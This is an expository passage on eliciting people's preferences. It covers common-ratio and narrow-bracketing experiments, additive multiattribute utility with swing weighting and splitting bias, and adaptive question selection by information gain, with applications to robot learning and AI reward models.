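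*Reconsidering the common ratio effect* (Schmidt and Seidl, 2014) added the missing version. Each of 162 students at Kiel University answered one question, with real payments of up to €4 decided by drawing numbered marbles. The table shows the choice from its simplest form to its merged form.

| Version | Safer option | Riskier option | Chose riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple choice | €3 for sure | 80% chance of €4 | 51% |
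| Two stages | The same, after a 75% chance of ending with nothing | The same, after a 75% chance of ending with nothing | 50% |
| One stage, split | 25% €3, 75% nothing | 20% €4, 5% nothing, 75% nothing | 55% |
| One stage, merged | 25% €3, 75% nothing | 20% €4, 80% nothing | 73% |

Adding a stage made almost no difference, and neither did multiplying the probabilities across stages. The share choosing the riskier option rose sharply only when the two separate chances of winning nothing were merged into a single chance. Schmidt and Seidl conclude that compound independence and reduction held, while coalescing failed. This fits Birnbaum's findings on branch splitting, because a bad outcome seems to count for more when it is listed twice.

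The evidence for the two assumptions that held is fairly weak because each version had only 40 or 41 students. The simple and two-stage versions differed by about 1 percentage point, but the margin of error was about 22 points either way, so the study could have missed a large effect. The evidence against coalescing is not strong either. The 18-point gap between the split and merged forms was statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.043) but not on a two-sided one (p = 0.087).

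An earlier experiment by the economist Robin Cubitt and colleagues also points the other way. According to Schmidt and Seidl, 38% of its participants took the riskier option in the simple choice and 66% did so in the two-stage version. That is a clear failure of compound independence. Schmidt and Seidl say they can't explain why their own result was different.

If the Kiel pattern is right, the utilities from simple questions would predict choices about a complex lottery fairly well when the interviewer presents it in stages or with its branches split, and badly when she merges the branches. Decisions outside the laboratory don't come with a fixed list of branches. A surgeon could describe two causes of failure separately or give the total risk, and a patient might accept the operation under one description and refuse it under the other.

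### Gambles that a person holds together

All of this concerns the branches of a single lottery, only one of which will occur. The patient will not experience both partial recovery and no improvement, so the interviewer can ask about each outcome without considering how they would combine. But someone who holds several gambles at once receives the payoffs from all of them, and the value of one can depend on what the others pay.

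Experimenters use this difference when they pay participants for one randomly chosen answer. The questions then work like branches of a single lottery, and only one of them determines the payment. But this method relies on people treating each question as if it were the only one, which is compound independence again. Researchers have found conflicting evidence on whether random payment distorts choices, and Schmidt and Seidl avoided the issue by asking each student only one question.

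In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman showed what can go wrong when payoffs do add up. They asked people to imagine facing two decisions together, and to look at both before answering:

- **First decision:** a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000.
- **Second decision:** a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most people (73%) chose the safe option for the gain and the risky option for the loss. The problem with this combination becomes clear when the payoffs are added together.

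| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | Gain $240 | Lose $760 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | Gain $250 | Lose $750 |

The popular combination is worse by $10 whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the two combinations as single lotteries, everyone chose the better one. Economists use the term "narrow bracketing" for making each decision as if the others did not exist. Each answer can be sincere and stable, so asking the two questions again would not reveal the mistake.

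*Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) repeated the experiment with real money, and 28% of participants chose the dominated combination, while only 11% chose the combination that beats it. The rest chose two safe options or two risky ones, which doesn't show whether they had considered the decisions together. Dominated choices were more common in a representative survey about large imaginary sums. Presenting the decisions in combined form eliminated dominated choices in the laboratory and made them much rarer in the survey.

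Rabin and Weizsäcker also proved that almost any narrow bracketer is exposed to this mistake. For nearly every attitude to risk, there is some pair of simple, independent decisions in which choosing separately leads to a dominated combination. The exception is constant absolute risk aversion, which means that adding the same sum to every outcome never changes a person's choice. Her utility might be −exp(−ax), where a is her degree of risk aversion. If X and Y are independent gambles, then

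E[exp(−a(X + Y))] = E[exp(−aX)] × E[exp(−aY)].

To make this product as small as possible, she can minimise each factor separately, so her best choice of X is the same whatever Y is. The same is true of people who care only about the average payoff, because averages add. Anyone else may give answers that don't fit together if an interviewer asks about gambles one at a time.

These experiments show that many people fail to consider their decisions together, but they can't show what people do instead. *Revealing choice bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2024) tested narrow bracketing directly by giving people the same decision both alone and alongside another. A narrow bracketer should choose the same way both times, while a broad bracketer should choose whatever gives the best total. The experiments covered investing, dividing money between two strangers, and shopping for imaginary fruit.

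In one investment problem, Ellis and Freeman gave 99 people two accounts. In the first, participants divided 10 tokens between an asset that paid $1 per token if a die landed on 1 to 3 and an asset that paid $1.20 per token if it landed on 4 to 6. In the second, they divided 16 tokens between an asset that paid $1 per token on 1 to 3 and an asset that paid $1 per token on 4 to 6. Anyone who held both assets in each account could move one token to the $1.20 asset in the first account and one token to the 1-to-3 asset in the second. They would then earn 20 cents more if the die landed on 4 to 6 and the same amount otherwise. Only 12 of the 99 people chose allocations that couldn't be improved this way.

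Across the three experiments, 40–43% of people made choices consistent with narrow bracketing, and 0–16% with broad bracketing. Many fitted neither pattern, at least partly because the tests allow little room for error. Ellis and Freeman then asked which model best described each person, after adjusting for how easily each model could fit by chance. They classified 74% of people as narrow bracketers, 13% as broad bracketers and 6% as something in between.

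An interviewer can prevent the mistake by adding up the payoffs before she asks anything. Tversky and Kahneman's problem has eight possible totals, from a loss of $1,000 to a gain of $1,000. She would find the person's utility for each total and combine these utilities with the probabilities. If every larger total gets a higher utility, the popular combination will rank below the one that beats it. Five independent gambles with two outcomes each can produce 32 different totals, but a computer can do the arithmetic. Finding out which other risks the person already carries is harder. Someone's answers about a retirement account may be consistent and still lead to a bad investment if the interviewer doesn't know that the person's job depends on the same industry as the investment.

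## Breaking an outcome into separate attributes

A person who values a lottery through its outcomes must still judge each outcome as a whole, which can be hard. Partial recovery might mean less pain but a weaker arm and a year of exercises. A job offer combines pay, interesting or dull work, travel and holidays. Decision analysts divide such outcomes into attributes, ask about each one, and add up the answers. They call the result an additive multiattribute utility.

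### Scoring, weighting and adding

For an option x with n attributes, the formula is

V(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x)

Each score v runs from 0 for the worst level on offer to 100 for the best, and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose a woman is comparing jobs that differ in four ways:

| Attribute | Worst to best | Swing points | Weight | Score, job A | Score, job B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
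| Salary | $50,000 to $70,000 | 100 | 0.40 | 50 | 100 |
| Work | Dull to absorbing | 80 | 0.32 | 75 | 25 |
| Commute | 60 to 10 minutes | 50 | 0.20 | 80 | 40 |
| Holiday | 15 to 30 days | 20 | 0.08 | 0 | 100 |

Job A scores 0.40 × 50 + 0.32 × 75 + 0.20 × 80 + 0.08 × 0 = 60. Job B scores 64 by the same formula, so it ranks first.

The points in the table come from swing weighting. The interviewer asks the woman to imagine a job with every attribute at its worst level, and to pick the attribute she would most like to move to its best level. She picks salary, and the interviewer gives that improvement 100 points. She then rates the other improvements against it. Dividing each improvement's points by the total of 250 gives its weight.

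This is safer than asking how important salary is, because a weight has meaning only for a particular range. If the jobs paid between $50,000 and $90,000, and each dollar mattered equally to her, the salary swing would be worth 200 points out of 350, and its weight would rise to 0.57. In the experiments in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, people adjusted their weights too little when the range changed. The bias was smaller when the researchers inferred weights by regression than when people stated the ratios directly.

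Keeping an attribute's weight the same when its range changes can reverse a ranking. If the woman kept the weight on salary at 0.40 over the wider range, an extra $20,000 would add 20 points to a job's score instead of 40. The formula would then rank the raise below a move from dull to absorbing work, which adds 32 points, even though she prefers the raise.

The interviewer can check the weights by asking the woman to compare two jobs that differ in only two attributes. For example, one job pays $50,000 with a 10-minute commute, and the other pays $60,000 with a 60-minute commute. Both offer absorbing work and 20 days' holiday. If she finds the two jobs equally good, the whole commute swing is worth half the salary swing, which matches her 50 points. Such questions are easier because fewer attributes differ, and three of them can determine four weights.

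When someone compares two jobs that differ only in salary and commute, her answer shouldn't depend on the attributes the jobs share. If she would accept the longer commute for an extra $10,000 when the work is absorbing but not when it is dull, no single weight for commuting can describe her preferences. She violates a condition that decision theorists call preferential independence. The interviewer can test this condition by changing the shared attributes and asking again. Cho (1992) writes in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation* that many analysts add up weighted attribute scores without making this check.

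### When adding up reduces error

Ravinder and Kleinmuntz (1991), in *Random error in additive decompositions of multiattribute utility*, examined how inconsistency in the simple judgments carries through to the total, and when the total is still more consistent than a single overall rating. The easiest case has n equally weighted attributes whose scores all have errors with standard deviation σ. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ (rho), the standard deviation of the total is

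σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

Suppose someone rates the same job repeatedly, and her overall ratings have a standard deviation of 10, as do her ratings on each of four attributes. If the errors in the attribute ratings are independent, the average of the four has a standard deviation of 5. If the errors correlate at 0.5, it has a standard deviation of 7.9. Using twelve attributes instead of four would reduce the standard deviation to 2.9 with independent errors but only to 7.4 with correlated errors, and adding more attributes would never bring the latter below 7.1.

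Errors will correlate if a person's pleasure at the salary also raises her ratings of the commute and the holidays. Splitting the outcome also helps less when one attribute dominates the total. With weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the error in the total has a standard deviation of 7.2 even if the individual errors are independent.

All these figures assume that the interviewer knows the weights exactly. Cho's analysis lets the weights vary as well. If all the errors are independent, the variance of the total is approximately

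Σ wⱼ² × (variance of score j) + Σ vⱼ² × (variance of weight j)

A job might score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on four equally weighted attributes, with errors in those scores contributing 25 to the variance of the overall score. If each weight also has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the weights add another 41. The standard deviation of the overall score then rises from 5 to 8.1, which removes most of the benefit of splitting the outcome into attributes.

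That is probably too pessimistic, because errors in weights that must add up to 1 can't be independent: if one weight is too high, the others together are too low. If the interviewer rescales the weights to add up to 1, errors of the same size contribute only 5 to the variance, and the standard deviation is 5.5. The weights then matter most for jobs that are very good in some ways and very bad in others, while a job that scored 60 on everything would be worth 60 whatever the weights.

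Splitting an outcome into more attributes brings diminishing gains. *Decomposition, interdependence and precision in multiattribute utility measurements* (1997) treated the weights as random and calculated that adding attributes beyond about ten reduces the variance very little. The psychologist Ward Edwards had reached a similar limit from practice. Cho quotes his rule of thumb that eight attributes are plenty and fifteen are too many.

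### Steadier scores, but perhaps not steadier rankings

Experiments support the basic prediction. Ravinder (1992), in *Random error in holistic evaluations and additive decompositions of multiattribute utility*, had people evaluate options as a whole and attribute by attribute, then repeat both tasks later. The additive totals had significantly less random error than the holistic evaluations, both in the group that saw three attributes and in the group that saw five. The number of attributes made no significant difference. Correlated errors could explain this, since at a correlation of 0.5 the formula above gives similar values for three attributes (8.2) and five (7.7).

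Cho had participants evaluate six imaginary jobs at four levels of detail, from one overall rating to ratings on twelve specific attributes, and repeat the evaluations two weeks later. Scores for each job changed less between sessions when participants used more attributes. Most of this improvement came from the first divisions. But the correlation between the two sessions' scores didn't change significantly with the number of attributes. Cho concludes that dividing an evaluation into attributes makes each option's score less variable but may not make the order of the options more consistent.

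Averaging can produce this combination by itself. If someone answers at random on a scale from 0 to 100, her two overall ratings of the same job will differ by 33 points on average. If she instead rates twelve attributes at random in each session and the interviewer averages them, the two averages will differ by only about 9 points, because both will be close to 50. Her scores look much steadier, but they contain no information about any job, and the correlation between sessions is zero with either method.

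Cho's participants were surely not answering at random, and a correlation across six jobs is too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement. Cho also describes a 1980 experiment by the psychologist Gordon Pitz and colleagues, in which additive totals were more sensitive than overall ratings to differences between apartments. This is evidence that decomposition can preserve real distinctions while averaging out noise. An interviewer who only needs to know which job someone prefers should still check whether the ranking is repeatable, because stable scores don't guarantee a repeatable ranking.

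People may not need to break an outcome into separate attributes when it has only a few. *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* reports an experiment on air pollution policies that differed in illness, deaths and cost to consumers. People's direct judgments of these three-part outcomes were already quite reliable over two weeks.

### More detail, more weight

Splitting an objective into several attributes can increase the total weight people give it. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives, divided into three, four, five or six attributes. When an objective appeared as several attributes, their combined weight was significantly larger than the weight people gave it as a single attribute. This splitting bias appeared with several weighting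 methods, but it was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgments of whole options.

An earlier study by Weber, which Cho describes, found the same thing with cars. Some participants weighted cost per mile as one attribute, while others weighted depreciation and running costs separately. The two groups agreed on the relative weights of the other attributes, but the second group gave cost more weight in total. But participants chose which set of attributes to use, so those who divided cost in two may already have cared more about it.

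*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes that this happens because people start by dividing the weight equally among the attributes they see, then adjust towards their real preferences but stop too soon. Suppose cost, safety and comfort each deserve a third of the weight. If cost is split into two equal parts, each part should get a sixth. A person who starts with a quarter for each of the four attributes and moves only halfway to the correct weights will give each part of cost about 21%. Cost then gets about 42% of the weight instead of 33%, although the person's values haven't changed.

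Some of the evidence for this bias comes from group averages, and Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, argue that averages can't establish how individuals behave. When people disagree about what matters most, their average weights become more equal, even if each person's weights are far from equal. The averages are still informative, because if everyone's weights for the two parts of cost added up to their weight for the whole, the averages would add up too. A gap between comparable groups therefore shows that splitting cost changed some people's weights, but not how many people's or by how much.

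Asking each person to weight the attributes in both versions avoids the problem. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, employees of an electric utility weighted environmental and economic attributes once in a flat list and once in a hierarchy. The differences between their two sets of weights were consistent with insufficient adjustment. An interviewer can check her own results with the same comparison. If the two sets of weights rank the options differently, the ranking depends partly on how she organised the attributes.

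### Features that overlap in value

An additive formula also assumes that an improvement is worth the same no matter what else comes with it. Suppose a man values a short commute at 40 points and the freedom to work from home at 30 points, judging each on its own. The formula therefore gives 70 points to a job with both. But he would hardly ever commute if he could work from home, so the two together are worth only 45 points to him. If he values a raise at 55 points, he will choose the raise over the job with both features, but the formula will predict the opposite.

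Questions about each feature alone won't reveal the mistake, as with the parent offered night shifts and a long commute. The interviewer has to ask at least one question about the combination, such as how much the short commute is worth in a job he can do from home. She can then subtract 25 points whenever both features are present. Four attributes have 6 pairs and twelve have 66, so correcting for every pair soon takes more questions than most people will answer. It would also miss any effect that appears only when three features occur together.

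Many decision analysts consider the correction unnecessary. Cho reviews several studies in which an additive formula closely approximated preferences even though independence didn't strictly hold. The psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan argued in 1974 that such formulas work because more of a good attribute usually makes an option better, and because moderate errors in the weights seldom matter much.

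A formula that approximates someone's preferences well across many options can still be wrong about the one they are about to choose. It overrates options whose features have overlapping benefits because it counts the same benefit twice, and this tends to push those options to the top of the ranking. Before recommending the top option, an interviewer should check whether any of its features give the person the same benefit.

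### Finding the weights from choices

In swing weighting, people give numbers, which can introduce the distortions that affect prices and ratings. An analyst can instead keep the additive formula but infer the weights from people's choices between whole options, as market researchers do when they ask customers to choose between products.

The marketing researcher Olivier Toubia and colleagues introduced the polyhedral method in the early 2000s. The interviewer starts with the region of all attribute weights that are still possible. She asks the respondent to choose between two products that would be equally good at some set of weights near the region's centre. The answer cuts away roughly half of the region, and she repeats the process with the rest. With many attributes, however, successive cuts can be almost parallel, leaving a region that is narrow in one direction and still long in another.

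In *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) reverse the order of the steps. Their method finds the smallest ball that contains the region of remaining possibilities and places cuts through the ball's centre at right angles to one another. For each cut, it then solves a system of linear equations to find two products that would be equally good exactly along that cut. They prove that the widest distance across the region shrinks by at least a constant proportion each round, a guarantee that earlier versions lacked. In their simulations with additive utilities, the method converged about as fast as the standard one.

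A cut that isolates one weight doesn't produce a question about one attribute. Suppose there are three attributes, and the interviewer wants to know whether the first has a weight above 0.4. She needs a product that scores 60 points higher on the first attribute and 40 points lower on each of the others. Its advantage is then

60w₁ − 40(w₂ + w₃) = 60w₁ − 40(1 − w₁) = 100w₁ − 40,

which is positive only if w₁ is above 0.4. The person has to compare products that differ in every respect. A paired question that varies two attributes is easier, but it shows only how those two weights compare with each other.

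The proof also assumes that people never make mistakes. One wrong answer permanently removes the true weights from the region. Bayesian methods avoid this by making some weights less probable instead of excluding them.

*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that adjusts the weights a little after each choice. The system explains how to fill in a Sudoku cell, and it has to learn which explanations people find easy. One example explanation uses 4 known numbers and 3 rules of the puzzle. Another uses 8 numbers and only 1 rule, which makes it longer but easier to follow.

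In a simplified version with two attributes, the system might start by giving numbers and rules a weight of 1 each. A lower total means a better explanation. The totals are 7 and 9, so the system predicts that the user will choose the shorter explanation, but she chooses the longer one. The system subtracts the chosen explanation's features from the rejected one's, multiplies the result by a learning rate such as 0.1, and adds it to the weights. The weights become 0.6 for numbers and 1.2 for rules, which gives both explanations a total of 6. A second such choice would put the longer explanation ahead.

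Attributes measured on very different scales disrupt this kind of learning, because the largest numbers cause the largest changes in the weights. Foschini and colleagues therefore rescale the features as the system learns. The system with this change and a better way of choosing pairs produced better explanations than the standard approach for both simulated and real users.

### Judging parts in machine learning

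Developers of AI systems have also asked people about individual attributes. In 2018 the roboticist Chandrayee Basu and colleagues asked people to choose between two robot movements and then say which feature had mattered most to their choice. A person might choose the slower movement because it stays further from a table. Her choice alone is consistent with many ways of weighting the features, but her explanation shows that distance mattered most. Robots learned faster from both answers than from choices alone, provided that people could correctly say why they had chosen.

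In 2022, DeepMind divided good conduct for its dialogue system Sparrow into 23 rules, such as not making threats. Raters judged whether Sparrow had broken a particular rule. DeepMind also asked raters which reply was better overall. In 2023, the computer scientist Zeqiu Wu and colleagues had people mark the passages of an answer that were irrelevant or false, and note missing information. They trained a separate reward model on each type of error and combined the rewards in a weighted sum, which is a form of additive multiattribute utility.

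Rubrics and checklists extend the idea by turning one judgment of a reply into a list of specific questions. In 2024 Jonathan Cook and colleagues tested checklists with both human and model judges. When people had a checklist while scoring replies, agreement between them rose from 0.19 to 0.26, still low on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When a language model answered the checklist instead of giving one score, its verdicts exactly matched human preferences 52% of the time, up from 46%.

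In 2025 Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, trained models using ratings from other models that judged answers against rubrics. The trained models did better on medical questions than models trained on a judge's overall score without a rubric. Results were better when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating than when it scored each item and a formula added up the scores. But the medical test was also marked with rubrics, which may have favoured models trained that way.

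Results from model judges can't show whether people find rubric questions easier, or whether a rubric captures what they want. Agreement between models may only mean that the items are clear. The choice of items also sets the weights, even if nobody intends it. If a rubric has five items on accuracy and one on tone, each worth a point, tone gets 17% of the weight. Splitting the tone item into three would raise that to 38%.

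## Choosing the next question: informative or easy

An interviewer who asks everyone the same list of questions wastes many of them. Once a woman has refused $40 for a lottery ticket, offering her $20 for it will teach the interviewer almost nothing. Adaptive methods avoid this by choosing each question in light of the answers so far. Most of them repeat three steps:

1. List the preferences the person might have, and give each a probability.
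2. Choose the question that scores best on some criterion.
3. After the answer, multiply each probability by the chance that someone with those preferences would have given that answer. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

The third step is Bayes' rule. If ω (omega) stands for one possible set of preferences, then

P(ω | answer) ∝ P(answer | ω) × P(ω),

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

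Suppose a household robot has to learn how fast its owner wants it to move when it clears the table. The robot starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be her ideal. Assume that she loses one unit of utility for each metre per second by which the robot misses her ideal, and that she follows the logit rule with λ = 1. The robot asks whether she would prefer 2 or 8 m/s, and she picks 8. The probability that her ideal is above 5 m/s rises from 50% to 93%. It stays below 100% because she might have picked 8 by mistake, and later answers can still correct that.

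Bayes' rule determines the third step, but the interviewer still needs a criterion for the second. One obvious criterion, asking the question that would narrow down the possibilities most, can lead to questions that nobody can answer.

### How volume removal goes wrong

Volume removal, a popular criterion in robotics in the late 2010s, scores a question by how much of the total probability the answer is expected to remove in step 3, before rescaling. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses the robot's speed to show a problem with this criterion. A question that cuts the range in half scores well, so the robot might ask whether its owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. She can hardly tell these apart, and under the assumptions above she would pick the speed nearer her ideal only 55% of the time.

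The criterion can do worse still. Let p be the probability that she picks the first option, averaged over all the preferences she might have. If she picks it, a share p of the total probability remains and 1 − p disappears. If she picks the second option, 1 − p remains and p disappears. The expected amount removed is therefore

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

This score reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half. If we show her the same movement twice, she picks each copy half the time whatever her preferences, so p is one half. This question therefore gets the highest possible score, even though her answer reveals nothing about her preferences.

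The score is misleading because every possibility loses half of its probability in step 3, and rescaling gives it back. Bıyık and colleagues point out that volume removal has worked well in practice only because the best question is hard to find, so the software usually stops at a question that is merely better than its neighbours.

### Subtracting the person's own uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues recommend choosing questions by information gain instead, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the person's preferences. For a choice between two options, the uncertainty in an answer with probability p is

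h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

measured in bits. It is 1 when p is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. The information gain of a question is then

h(p) − average over ω of h(P(first option | ω)).

The first term is the interviewer's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the interviewer knew the person's preferences perfectly, because the person might still hesitate or make a mistake. A good question therefore has an answer that the interviewer can't predict but the person can give confidently.

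| Question | Interviewer's uncertainty | Person's own uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical options | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2 or 8 m/s | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Splits the possibilities evenly, 95% correct | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Everyone prefers the same option, 95% correct | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Volume removal gives the first four questions the same score, while information gain gives them different scores. Information gain is also zero for an easy question that everyone answers the same way.

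Planning the best sequence of questions in advance is computationally intractable in general, so the robot picks the best single question each time. Choosing that question takes about as much computation as volume removal does.

### What the experiments found

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving a car, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. They generated 100 artificial users with random preferences, who answered by the logit rule. Information gain led to faster learning in every task. In the control problem, users gave an average of 2.8 wrong answers with information gain and 6.0 with volume removal. In the other three tasks, the averages were 3.3 to 3.5 with information gain and 5.1 to 5.6 with volume removal. The difference was largest among the early questions, when a wrong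 answer can make the later questions worse.

Information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing questions at random, so most of the improvement in ease comes from avoiding the near-ties that volume removal tends to select. The simulated users also made errors in exactly the way the selection method assumes, which makes the simulations a favourable test of the method.

Fifteen people answered questions about the driving and tossing tasks, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. For each task, a person saw 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, mixed in random order, without knowing which was which. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. They also said more often that they couldn't tell the two options apart when the question was chosen by volume removal, although this difference was statistically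 significant only for driving and tossing. At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, people watched a movement based on what each method had learned about them, and they preferred the one based on information gain.

The samples are small, but the comparison is within each person and the results are all in the same direction. The researchers measured ease with a rating on a seven-point scale. They did not repeat questions to see whether people contradicted themselves less often, and they had asked people to rank the features beforehand to encourage consistent answers.

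### Letting people answer "about equal"

A person who can't see a difference between two options still has to pick one in a forced choice, and her guess then counts as evidence. Bıyık and colleagues therefore tested a third answer, "about equal". Their model adds a parameter δ (delta), the smallest difference that a person notices:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + U(B) − U(A)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

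With δ = 0, nobody answers "about equal" and the model becomes the ordinary logit rule. With δ = 1, a person who values the options equally says so 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time. If A is better by 2 units, she picks A 73% of the time, says "about equal" 22% of the time and wrongly picks B 5% of the time, compared with 12% in a forced choice.

In the simulations, allowing "about equal" as an answer cut the number of wrong answers with information gain to between 1.1 and 1.7, while between 6 and 9 answers per user were "about equal". These answers are also informative because they suggest that the two options are close in value. Discarding that information slowed learning in three of the four tasks. People differ in how large a difference must be before they notice it (δ), but the robot can estimate δ along with the preferences, and in simulation this still worked better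 than forced choices.

All of this depends on what people mean by "about equal". Like a slider left at its centre, the answer may mean that someone values the options nearly equally, which is the model's assumption, or that she can't work out which is better. An interviewer can separate the two cases by offering "I can't decide" as a fourth answer, or by improving one option slightly and asking again. Someone who values two jobs equally should prefer whichever job then offers slightly more pay, but someone who finds them hard to compare will probably still be unsure.

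### When to stop

Each question takes time and patience. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, and the robot stops asking when the result is negative for every remaining question. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, for example, the robot would ask a question that provides 0.3 bits but not one that provides 0.05. They used simulations to choose a penalty that would make the robot stop at around the point where its estimates had levelled off. With 100 new artificial users, the rule stopped close to the best point in all four tasks.

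They also offer a proof that the rule is optimal. If the best next question isn't worth asking, they argue, then no series of questions is either, because answers overlap and together can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide alone. That holds for any fixed list of questions, but it leaves out the main advantage of an adaptive method, which is that one answer can show which question to ask next.

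Suppose a user cares either about the robot's speed or about its distance from the furniture, with equal probability, and the robot doesn't know whether she wants more or less of it. It has three questions available:

- **Which matters to you, speed or distance?** She answers correctly 90% of the time, which provides 0.53 bits.
- **Fast or slow?** If she cares about speed, she answers correctly. Otherwise she picks at random. This provides 0.50 bits.
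- **Near or far?** This also provides 0.50 bits, for the same reason.

If each question must provide more than 0.6 bits to be worth asking, no question qualifies on its own, and a robot following the stopping rule would stop. But if the robot asks what matters to her and then follows up on that feature, the second question provides 0.90 bits and the pair provides 1.43, more than the 1.2 bits needed to justify two questions. An interviewer who uses the stopping rule should therefore look at least two questions ahead, especially early on, when a general question may make specific ones more useful.

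### Large differences are not always easy

How well information gain identifies useful questions depends on how accurately people's errors are modeled. Under the logit rule, a question is easy when the options differ widely in value. This leaves out the trade-offs that Shubatt and Yang's value-dissimilarity ratio includes.

Suppose two features account for 65% and 35% of someone's utility, and the robot doesn't know which is which. It asks her to choose between option A, which is better on one feature, and option B, which is better by the same number of points on the other. With a gap of 2 points on each feature, the options differ in value by 0.65 × 2 − 0.35 × 2 = 0.6, and the logit rule with λ = 1 predicts that she will choose correctly 65% of the time. With a gap of 7.5 points, the difference in value is 2.25 and the prediction is 90%. A robot that maximises information gain will therefore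 choose the most extreme options it can find.

The value-dissimilarity ratio is 0.3 for both questions, because the larger gap increases the advantages and disadvantages in the same proportion. If errors depend on the ratio, she is no more accurate with the extreme options than with the moderate ones. An answer that is correct 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits, and one that is correct 65% of the time provides 0.07. Matching one of the easier questions takes eight of the harder ones at best, when every answer gives the robot new information, and about twelve if all the questions test the same point.

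The wrong error model also distorts what the robot infers from the answers. If it assumes that each answer is 90% reliable, then after two identical answers it will assign 99% probability to the preference they indicate. If the answers are really 65% reliable, it should assign 78%. Both answers will be wrong about 12% of the time, and the robot will then assign 99% probability to the opposite of what she wants. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by the accuracy of its model of the person.

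### Putting trade-offs into the formula

The repair requires only a change in the probabilities that go into the formula. For each possible set of preferences ω, the interviewer calculates the ratio r(ω) for the question and converts it into an accuracy. The simplest version of Shubatt and Yang's formula, with no slips under dominance and no curvature, is

accuracy(ω) = 0.5 + 0.5 × r(ω).

A person with preferences ω picks the option she prefers with this probability. The information gain becomes

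h(p) − average over ω of h(accuracy(ω)),

where p is again the average probability of picking the first option. The interviewer doesn't have to know the person's preferences to calculate the ratio, since she calculates it separately for each possibility and then averages. The same probabilities go into step 3 of the loop, which prevents the overconfidence.

Consider someone choosing between jobs. The type of work and the holidays each have a weight of 0.25. Salary and commuting have weights of 0.40 and 0.10, but the interviewer doesn't know which of them has the larger weight. She can ask about either of two pairs:

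- **Two differences:** job A is 10 points better on salary and job B is 10 points better on commuting. The other attributes are equal.
- **Four differences:** the same, but job A also has work that is 10 points better and job B has holidays that are 10 points better.

| Pair | Difference in value | Gain under the logit rule | Ratio | Accuracy from the ratio | Gain from the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
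| Two differences | 3 | 0.72 bits | 0.6 | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| Four differences | 3 | 0.72 bits | 0.3 | 65% | 0.07 bits |

The logit rule gives the pairs the same score because work and holidays cancel out. If errors depend on the ratio, the simpler pair provides four times as much information. This is only because people would answer it more accurately, as the formula has no separate term for simplicity.

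The revised formula also limits what an interviewer can learn from choices. Suppose that only two attributes matter, and she wants to know whether their weights are 0.52 and 0.48 or the reverse. If she gives each job an equal advantage on one attribute, the ratio is 0.04, the accuracy is 52%, and an answer provides about 0.001 bits. Making the differences between the jobs much larger would raise the accuracy under the logit rule, but not under the ratio, because the trade-off grows as fast as the difference in value. So as an adaptive method estimates someone's preferences more precisely, the questions that would refine the estimate further are the ones that the person can't answer reliably.

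Bıyık and colleagues tried a simpler method with a similar aim. When they tested the stopping rule, they penalized a question less if its options differed mainly in one feature. This is sensible when the robot doesn't know whether the person wants more or less of that feature, as with speed. It is less useful for salary, because everyone wants more, so the answer to a question about salary alone is predictable. The penalty also depends on the raw differences in features, regardless of how much each feature matters to the person. For the artificial users, such questions were no easier than any others.

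### Efficient surveys and inconsistent people

Survey researchers had faced the same conflict years earlier in discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between products or policies described by several attributes. A design is statistically efficient if it would estimate the weights precisely, assuming that every answer contains the same amount of error. The most efficient designs tend to make the options differ on every attribute, so that each choice helps estimate all the weights, but the resulting questions also give people the most to trade off.

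Louviere, Islam and colleagues (2008), in *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*, ran 44 experiments on two types of product, varying the number of attributes and how far apart their levels were. As the designs became more statistically efficient, people's answers became less consistent. This held regardless of the number of attributes, and after the researchers accounted for differences in people's preferences.

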